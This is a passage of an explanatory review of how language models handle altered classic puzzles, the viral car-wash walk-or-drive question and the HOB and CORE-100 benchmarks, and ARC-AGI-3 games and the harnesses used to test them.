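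Jang and colleagues also used embeddings to compare each paragraph of the models' reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered questions. When a reasoning model answered wrongly, its later paragraphs tended to resemble the original solution more than its earlier ones did. Cutting the reasoning short helped on altered competition mathematics problems. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's score on them rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

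These models date from the first half of 2025. A later study, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), tested eight models with and without reasoning on 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Reasoning helped seven of the eight, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. But most of the problems were disguised versions of classic ones, so a model that recognized the original could still use its solution.

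One of them did reverse the famous answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show has a car behind one of three doors and an animal behind each of the others. The player picks a door, the host opens another with an animal behind it, and the player should then switch. In the altered version, both animals are sheep, and the player wants a particular one, the "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with a sheep that isn't golden. There are three equally likely cases:

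- The player picked the golden sheep. The host has to reveal the ordinary one.
- The player picked the ordinary sheep. The host has to reveal the golden one, so this case did not happen.
- The player picked the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.

The probability that the player already has the golden sheep is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the player should not switch. Several models answered "switch". Their error is weaker evidence than a wrong answer about the fish, because the calculation is hard and many people would get it wrong too.

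Current models are much better at ordinary puzzles than models from 2025. In *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 puzzles from an online puzzle forum. But these puzzles were unaltered, and a good score on originals is weak evidence of a good score on altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the original riddles and the worst on the altered ones.

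### A new story or a new structure?

An altered version of a famous puzzle usually keeps the story and changes the logic. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Memorization*, changed the story and the logic separately, using puzzles about what people know about one another's knowledge.

The best known of these puzzles is about children with muddy foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. If there are two children, a child who sees a clean forehead knows at once that her own is muddy. If neither knows in the first round, each must have seen mud on the other, so in the second round both know they are muddy.

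The researchers set puzzles with this logic in three classic stories and four new ones, including one in which gymnasts learn which of the others have reached a final. They also changed the structure so that each participant could see only a random selection of the others. In every puzzle, the model played one of ten participants and had to answer in the first round in which the solution could be worked out. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for the four models in the main analysis.

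| Model | Classic story, usual structure | New story, usual structure | Classic story, changed structure | New story, changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The new stories hardly affected scores, but the changed structure lowered every score sharply. The researchers left out five other models that did no better than guessing on the muddy children puzzle. The instructions told models to answer before explaining, which may be why even Claude Opus 4.6 was among those five.

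Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models recognize a familiar type of problem under a new story and apply its solution. They call this pattern-based reasoning. Remembering a particular puzzle is the extreme case. Recognizing a type of problem is close to the middle of the range between matching word patterns and having a world model, since a model has to understand a story about gymnasts fairly well to see that it poses the same problem as the muddy children puzzle.

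The changed structure was harder as well as less familiar. With the usual structure, if *k* children are muddy and the father says that at least *q* are, a short formula shows that the muddy ones know in round *k* − *q* + 1. The changed structure has no such formula. The announcement in these puzzles was that at least eight of the ten participants had the property in question, which leaves 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 possible combinations. A solver has to eliminate combinations round by round, keeping track of what each participant can see.

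The problems in the last two columns have identical logic, so difficulty can't explain the difference between the columns. A classic story with a changed structure is an altered famous puzzle, and GPT-5 did much worse on those than on the same problems in a new story. This fits the idea that a classic story leads the model to give the classic solution. But GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

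### Might the asker have misquoted the puzzle?

Giving the well-known answer to an altered puzzle may be a sensible guess about what the asker wanted, because someone who sends a model a famous riddle with one word changed may well have remembered it wrongly. In one of Yan and colleagues' altered problems, two cars leave cities 300 kilometres apart and drive in opposite directions, and the model has to say how many hours they will take to meet. The expected answer is that they never will. Hardly anyone would seriously ask this, so a helpful teacher might assume that the cars were meant to drive towards each other.

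Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is reasonable because questions that look like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that a model looking for a trick is not evaluating what the question requires, whether one calls that pattern matching or rational inference. That reply works less well against the misquotation objection. A model that treats "Monday" as a slip for "Friday" has read the question closely, and its mistake, if it is one, is about what the asker meant.

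Jang and colleagues found that models sometimes dismissed an unusual condition as a typing error or a bad translation. In one case, the question stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model decided that the word "not" was a mistake. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B considered the changed condition in 96% of its answers to the altered puzzles, according to a judge model, but only 38% of those answers were right. So when it answered wrongly, it had usually noticed the change and then set it aside.

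A tester can tell the model that the wording is exact to check how many of its errors come from treating the change as a misquotation. The warning should remove most of the errors if that is the main cause, and fewer if the model is following the pattern of the original puzzle.

Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and should be read literally. This warning raised the average score on altered problems from about 21% to 26%. The average on the originals, without the warning, was 73%, so the warning closed about a tenth of the gap. For o1, the score rose from 30% to 41%, which closed about a fifth of the gap.

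They also showed nine leading models the original problem and its solution as an example, together with the warning. The example and warning should make it clear that the asker knows the original problem and is asking a different one. The models' scores rose by 12.5 points on average, and o1 reached 49%, still far below its 86% on the originals.

Other studies had similar results with different instructions. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the problem contained no typing errors. They tried this on mathematics problems but not on the puzzles. The model's scores rose by 1 to 13 points on the altered problems and changed by at most 3 points on the originals. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge, and the models' scores on altered puzzles rose by 5 to 10 points.

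Together, these tests suggest that models from early 2025 made some of the errors, but probably not most, because they suspected a misquotation. The tests aren't conclusive, because a model may not believe the warning, as with the Tower of Hanoi, and because a warning can also help by hinting that the question has a catch. A warning can also make answers worse, as when Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 82% to 44% on the original problems. Yan and colleagues found that warned models often became too strict about wording. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of "fair" and gave no definite answer.

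A person who suspected a misquotation would probably mention it, and could answer both versions. Fascendini and colleagues left little room for this, because they asked for a single definitive answer and one sentence of explanation. They also didn't say that the wording was exact, so we can't tell from their study how many of the errors on altered riddles came from guesses that the asker had misquoted the riddle.

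Malek and colleagues' question about football fans doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either. Nobody could mistake it for a misquotation, but it also lacks the wording that would prompt the old solution, so both explanations predict the improvement. To avoid the objection, a tester needs a question that has a strong pattern answer but doesn't resemble any famous text, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

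## What did the car-wash question show?

On 15 February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question he had asked four chat assistants. He wanted to wash his car and the car wash was 50 metres away, so should he walk or drive? Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The post soon reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

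The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. The short distance is the cue for the pattern answer, "walk", since people who write about going somewhere 50 metres away nearly always recommend walking. The need to bring the car is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact about the situation that rules out the pattern answer.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

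Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, published a larger test four days after the post. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the question with no other instructions and had it choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its reasoning. Eleven models chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked every model ten more times, 33 never chose "drive" and only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite).

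The overall share of right answers was 21% in the single run and 20% in the ten runs (106 of 530). Repeating the question mainly showed which models had been lucky. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats. In every run it wrote a short essay on the energy needed to produce the food that a walker burns off. The first time, it concluded that driving pollutes less, so it gave the right answer for a reason unrelated to getting the car to the car wash.

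Some wrong answers came close to the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose "walk".

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay attributes most failures to small models and to models with "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right every time.

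The polling company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven models did better and 46 did worse, though GPT-5 was only slightly worse, with seven right answers out of ten.

### Asking about a gift card

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be at the car wash. But Li and colleagues point out that it may instead have learned that driving is the safer recommendation whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. In that case, the learned pattern also produces "drive", and the question no longer distinguishes between the two explanations.

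To test whether a model answered "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, a tester can change the errand to buying a gift card there. The distance is the same, but the car is no longer needed. A model that accounted for the car should change its answer to "walk", while one that tends to answer "drive" regardless will not.

Li and colleagues turn this into a score using two probabilities. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses to drive when the constraint is active, and pR the probability that it chooses to drive when the constraint has gone. The model's selectivity is

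S = pA − pR.

A model that always drives to wash the car and always walks to buy the gift card has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the constraint has a selectivity of 0, whether it always drives, always walks or picks at random.

There are two ways to lose points. Under-activation (UA) means missing a constraint that applies, which happens with probability 1 − pA. Over-activation (OA) means acting on a constraint that doesn't apply, which happens with probability pR. If a test contains equal numbers of both versions, the model's accuracy is the average of pA and 1 − pR. A test that contains only the car-washing version reports pA instead. The difference between the two figures is

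pA − (pA + 1 − pR)/2 = (pA + pR − 1)/2 = (OA − UA)/2.

A one-sided test overstates a model's accuracy if the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. The overstatement is half the difference between the two rates. For example, a model that always answers "drive" gets 100% on the one-sided test and 50% on the balanced one.

GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case. In Li and colleagues' main test, which covers many situations besides car washes, its pA was 0.92 and its pR was 0.31. Its selectivity was therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its balanced accuracy was (0.92 + 0.69)/2 = 0.805. It missed 8% of the constraints that applied and acted on 31% of those that didn't. A tester who asked only the constrained questions would therefore report a score of 0.92, which is higher than the balanced accuracy by (0.31 − 0.08)/2 = 0.115, or 0.111 with unrounded figures.

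### Moving the car wash further away

Li and colleagues also measured how the distance and the constraint combine. They used seven models that anyone can download, because this let them read off the probability of each possible next word. After the question, they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

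which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, and repeated it with a question about going out for coffee, where it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one.

If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance, and its curve would be flat. If the need for the car were one consideration among several, the curve would slope downwards like the coffee curve, but lie lower. All seven models had sloping curves. The correlation between the car-wash curve and the coffee curve was at least 0.80 for each model, and the same was true when the errand was getting petrol or replacing a flat tyre.

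For coffee 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B had a score of +8.4, which means it assigned "walk" about 4,400 times the probability of "drive". For a car wash at the same distance, the score was +4.9, or about 130 times the probability. The purpose of the trip made a large difference, but not nearly enough to change the answer. "Drive" first became the more probable answer at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

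Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to a car wash 100 metres away. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was +0.9, so a small shift towards driving was enough to change its answer. Li and colleagues conclude that it combined the distance and the constraint as the other models did, but started with a weaker preference for walking. This may help explain why it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and a different format.

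A sloping curve can be reasonable, though. Someone who is slightly unsure what the asker means could be more confident of "drive" at 10 kilometres than at 10 metres, and still answer "drive" both times. Adding independent pieces of evidence in log-odds produces this kind of shifted curve. The clear error is that in six of the seven models the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. The models also had no chance to write out any reasoning, so the curves describe only their immediate answers.

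### From one question to a hundred pairs

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts, to see how common such failures are. Of these, 142 are basic questions with a hidden constraint. The misleading cue may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a suggestive name. The constraint may be that an object has to be present, as the car must be at a car wash, or that the obvious method won't work, as with carrying a sofa home on foot. In other questions, the shop is closed or doesn't offer the service.

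Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on these questions. They averaged 61.5% when an object had to be present and between 82% and 93% for the other kinds of constraint. On 19 scenarios that Li and colleagues wrote in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

HOB includes versions without the constraint, but most of them change too many other things to be minimal pairs. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs in which the two versions differ by a small edit. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the best action for each version and the edit reversed that action. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. HOB's basic car-wash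 scenario apparently didn't qualify, since its number is on the list of scenarios that failed this check even after a rewrite.

In July 2026, the researchers gave ten models both versions of each scenario, seven times each. The table shows the probability of the action that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint applied and when it didn't.

| Model | Constraint applies (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) | One-sided score too high by |
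|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.055 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.075 |
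| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.099 |

Scoring the models only when the constraint was present would have overstated every model's performance. It would also have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, because that model never missed a constraint. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same action after the constraint was removed, so it ranked fourth on selectivity.

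DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model that scored higher than the human raters, but the margin was much smaller than the uncertainty in its score (0.82 to 0.92). The uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human score, so only the other six models were clearly less selective than the raters. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's judgments decided which pairs went into the test.

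Walking to the car wash is a more serious error than driving to collect a lamp, because the walker doesn't get the car washed, while the driver still gets the lamp home and wastes only a little petrol. Selectivity counts both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor measure of how useful a model's advice is, but a better measure of whether its answer depends on the constraint.

Models applied constraints that weren't there about equally often in every category, but most of the real constraints they missed were ones that required an object to be present. On the 16 scenarios of this kind, they respected the constraint 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% in each of the other categories. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time. By the summer of 2026, only some models could handle this kind of constraint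 reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100% on these 16 scenarios, while GPT-5.4 got 47% and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

Grading can introduce the same bias as one-sided scoring. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It graded all 480 correctly when given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response. When it was also given a description of the original constraint, it marked as wrong 95 of the 96 correct answers to questions without that constraint.

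### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden constraints differently, using 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out. Each included numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. A request might involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan that ignores it.

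The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8% of the requests, and eight models passed on fewer than 30%. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and selected versions that had made a model fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Adding more numbers to a request was associated with lower scores.

Models often noticed the problem and answered the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its answers. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86% of the time once it had recognized a trap, but their calculation leaves out the answers in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including those answers lowers the figure to around 60%.

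The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task. The models gave a satisfactory answer more than 90% of the time, so in these cases they mostly knew the fact but did not act on it. That fits Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the car wash, which mentioned the reason for driving and then chose walking.

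### Can a better prompt fix the answer?

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested which instructions would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommend driving to a car wash 100 metres away. One set of instructions used STAR, a framework for answering interview questions, and made the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order. Another gave the model a profile of the user, who was at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway. Jo ran each condition 20 times.

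| Instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR helped much more than the profile did. With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Jo suggests that writing down the goal brings out the constraint before the model settles on an answer. The differences between the last three rows are too small to show what the profile and the further background added.

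A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR instructions, the model answered "drive" 100 times out of 100. When Jo put the same framework into an interview-coaching program's instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines, the model answered "drive" 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

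According to Jo, the longer instructions made the model answer before it reasoned, because they included advice such as "Lead with specifics". In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by saying that the car had to be driven there. This shows that the order can matter, but Jo didn't test the long instructions without that advice, so something else in them may have caused most of the failures. The follow-up also had no trials of Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

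Neither of Jo's studies included the gift-card question, so an instruction that made a model recommend driving for every errand would have scored just as well. The test of impossible requests has the same flaw. Wu and colleagues found that telling a model to check first whether a task was feasible raised its score considerably, but a model that objected to every request would have scored perfectly.

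Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models and scored both versions of each CORE-100 pair. The prompts were instructions to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its selectivity by 0.041.

Listing the necessary conditions lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044, because the model chose the cautious action more often when it had no reason to. Every constraint GPT-5.4 had missed was about an object that had to be present, as in the car-wash question, and the prompt corrected only about one in 20 of these errors.

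A fourth prompt included an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 respected real constraints as often as before, but it applied constraints that weren't there much more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. This harm would not have shown up in a test that only included questions with real constraints.

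Despite these results, better prompts may still help. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the answer, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand has to choose before it can write the list or the steps. According to Jo, STAR fails when the model answers in that order. On HOB, which doesn't require this format, prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of questions it got right in all ten attempts, from 72% to 82% for questions with the constraint and from 59% to 71% for those without it. A stronger preference for caution can't explain gains on both kinds of question. For Llama 4 Scout, the same prompt raised the overall score but lowered the score on questions with the constraint from 67% to 57%.

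### Is the question fair?

The question doesn't specify where the car is. Someone who asks whether to drive 50 metres to wash a car seems to be asking something they should already know, so a cooperative reader might look for a situation in which the question makes sense, such as the car already being at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to walk there and then drive the car through the wash fits this reading, although Wunderlich treats the answer as a mistake.

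The models' explanations suggest that few of the errors came from assuming the car was already at the car wash. A model that had assumed this would probably have mentioned it, but Jo estimates that about 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers discussed only the distance, and about 20% added arguments about fuel or the environment. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. Sonnet 4.5 also recommended walking in 14 of 20 trials in which the user profile placed the car in the driveway.

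Stating the constraint helps. Li and colleagues added a clause to the CORE-100 questions giving the constraint, such as that the couch was too heavy to carry, and compared it with an equally long clause about the colour of the fabric. The informative clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. With it, every model respected the constraint at least 95% of the time. The models could use the constraint when told about it, but some often failed to infer it, which is what the question is meant to test.

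Another objection is that many people fail too. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents chose "walk", though they almost certainly knew that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. They had two buttons and little reason to think about the question. The raters for CORE-100, who had training and detailed instructions, chose the right action for 96.5% of the questions with a constraint, though the selection of pairs raised that figure.

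Some people also failed the question, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. When Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. That follow-up question gives a strong hint, but the model could not have used it without the relevant knowledge.

### After the question became famous

Opper's first test came so soon after the original post that the post was almost certainly not in the training data of any of the 53 models. This makes the five models that were always right more interesting than any model that has passed since. Their answers don't show that they reasoned about the car, though, because Wunderlich didn't also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. Claude Opus 4.6 later respected every constraint that was present in CORE-100,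 but in 18% of the cases where the constraint was absent, it acted as if it were present.

The question stopped being new within days. In a Hacker News thread that felix089 started in February 2026, a reader described asking Google Search about a car-wash question that most AI systems get wrong. Google's reply identified the "Car Wash Test" and explained why models fail it. This doesn't show that the question was already in a training corpus, because Google Search can draw on current web pages. But in IBM's article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question no longer works because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned."

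Scoring both versions gives some protection against this. A model that has only learned to answer "drive" will also give that answer when the errand is to buy the gift card, so pA and pR both rise and its selectivity doesn't. The protection is incomplete because the online discussions also explain why the answer is "drive". A model that learned the explanation could apply it correctly to both versions, and perhaps to the question about tyres as well.

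Danilevsky's verdict was too sweeping, since some models continued to fail. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 chose to walk and 12 to drive. In Opper's *I need to wash my car*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose to drive, but Grok 4.3 recommended walking to save time and fuel. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent, choosing to walk in another poll by Opper, in which Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive.

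In the poll where it answered correctly, GPT-5.5 added, without being asked, that walking would make sense if the person only wanted to check prices or buy supplies. This is essentially the gift-card test. Claude Fable 5 made a similar exception for buying soap, but it also called the question a "fun little logic trap", so it at least recognized the type of question and may have recognized the question itself.

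GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 are among the newest models with a published answer. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, both chose to drive, as did the other two models polled, and both explained that the car has to be at the car wash. By then, thousands of people had read or written that explanation online, so a model following word patterns could also have produced it.

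## What do unseen games and unpublished research problems show?

The car-wash question has only two possible answers, so a model could get it right by guessing. Some other tests use entirely new problems that take a long chain of correct steps to solve. These are not diverging questions, because word patterns don't suggest a particular answer, but guessing doesn't work on them. If a model chose each step by habit and was right 95% of the time, it would complete a 50-step solution in only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of attempts. With 99% per step, it would succeed in about 61%. A model can do better by checking its steps and correcting mistakes, but then it needs a way to tell a wrong step from a right one that looks equally familiar.

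### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop co-founded, launched a test made up of small video games with no stated rules or goal. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The grid changes only after an action, so speed doesn't matter. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

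In a game called LS20, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. They considered two of their own games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient, because two games could share most of their rules and still pass. If each separate solution takes 100 lines, for example, the pair fails only if one program of 100 lines or fewer can solve both.

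A model is unlikely to win these games by luck. The designers set a limit of one win per 10,000 attempts at a level for random play, with exceptions allowed for the introductory levels. Under that limit, the chance of winning five later levels in a row at random is at most 10⁻²⁰.

Early models sometimes treated unfamiliar games as familiar ones. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model would identify a game as Battleships or Pac-Man and be unable to revise that. An unfamiliar game can therefore still contain a cue if it looks enough like a famous one.

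Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models but doesn't publish them. These games pass through the developers' servers, so there is a small risk of a leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The foundation took these precautions because a model had evidently learned from many puzzles of the same type as those in its earlier tests, which used coloured grids. The test puzzles themselves were hidden, but when the foundation gave some of them to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles, and neither the codes nor ARC appeared in the prompt.

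### Scoring against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took when they first saw the game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level score is

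S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1%, and one that needs twice the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that clears only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%.

The foundation stops a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people needed. A completed level is therefore worth at least about (1/5)² = 4%, so a model with a total below 1% failed nearly all the levels rather than completing them slowly. A total of 62.7% is harder to interpret, because a model could get it by completing every level with 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

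Efficiency is also only indirect evidence of how a model plays. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can be as efficient as people without having learned the same concepts or revised the same hypotheses.

### The scores in 2026

At launch, the best model scored about 0.5% on the semi-private games. In May, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By December, three companies had models that scored above 97%. The table gives scores in percent for two versions of the harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test.

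| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% but does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results, attributes that score to the Provider Adapter and gives the standard scores for the last three models.

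Not every developer has caught up. In September, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, and in October DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%.

### Why the harness made such a difference

In ARC-AGI-3, a model receives the current picture, replies with an action, and receives the next picture. The harness determines what else the model receives. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the harness.

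The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind those actions, so it had to work out the game again before each move. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, adds that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could therefore lose its record of the experiments it had used to learn the rules.

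OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from earlier moves and condensed a long history instead of cutting off its beginning (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Neither setting gives a model any information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, even if they could normally work out the games. The model was likely to fail under the official harness whether or not it could work out the games, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't.

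ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the Provider Adapter. More reasoning narrowed the gap, mostly by raising the Standard score. It also made the test cheaper, because the model needed fewer actions to finish.

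### Writing the rules down as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another harness, which goes beyond adding memory by having the model write its theory of the game as a computer program. The program predicts the next picture from the current state and an action. The harness runs it on every move made so far and reports wrong predictions, which the model uses to correct the program.

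Once the program fits the record, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves without taking any actions in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict. In LS20, for example, the program predicts that a symbol will stay orange after touching a marker, but the symbol turns blue. The harness cancels the rest of the plan, and the model adds the missing rule to the program.

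On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool, and 99.2% in Schema. It finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Without checks against past moves | 62.3 |
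| Without the planning tools | 59.2 |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Stopping at a wrong prediction made the largest difference. In one level of LS20, the model ran without that feature and assumed that refuelling stations could be reused. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

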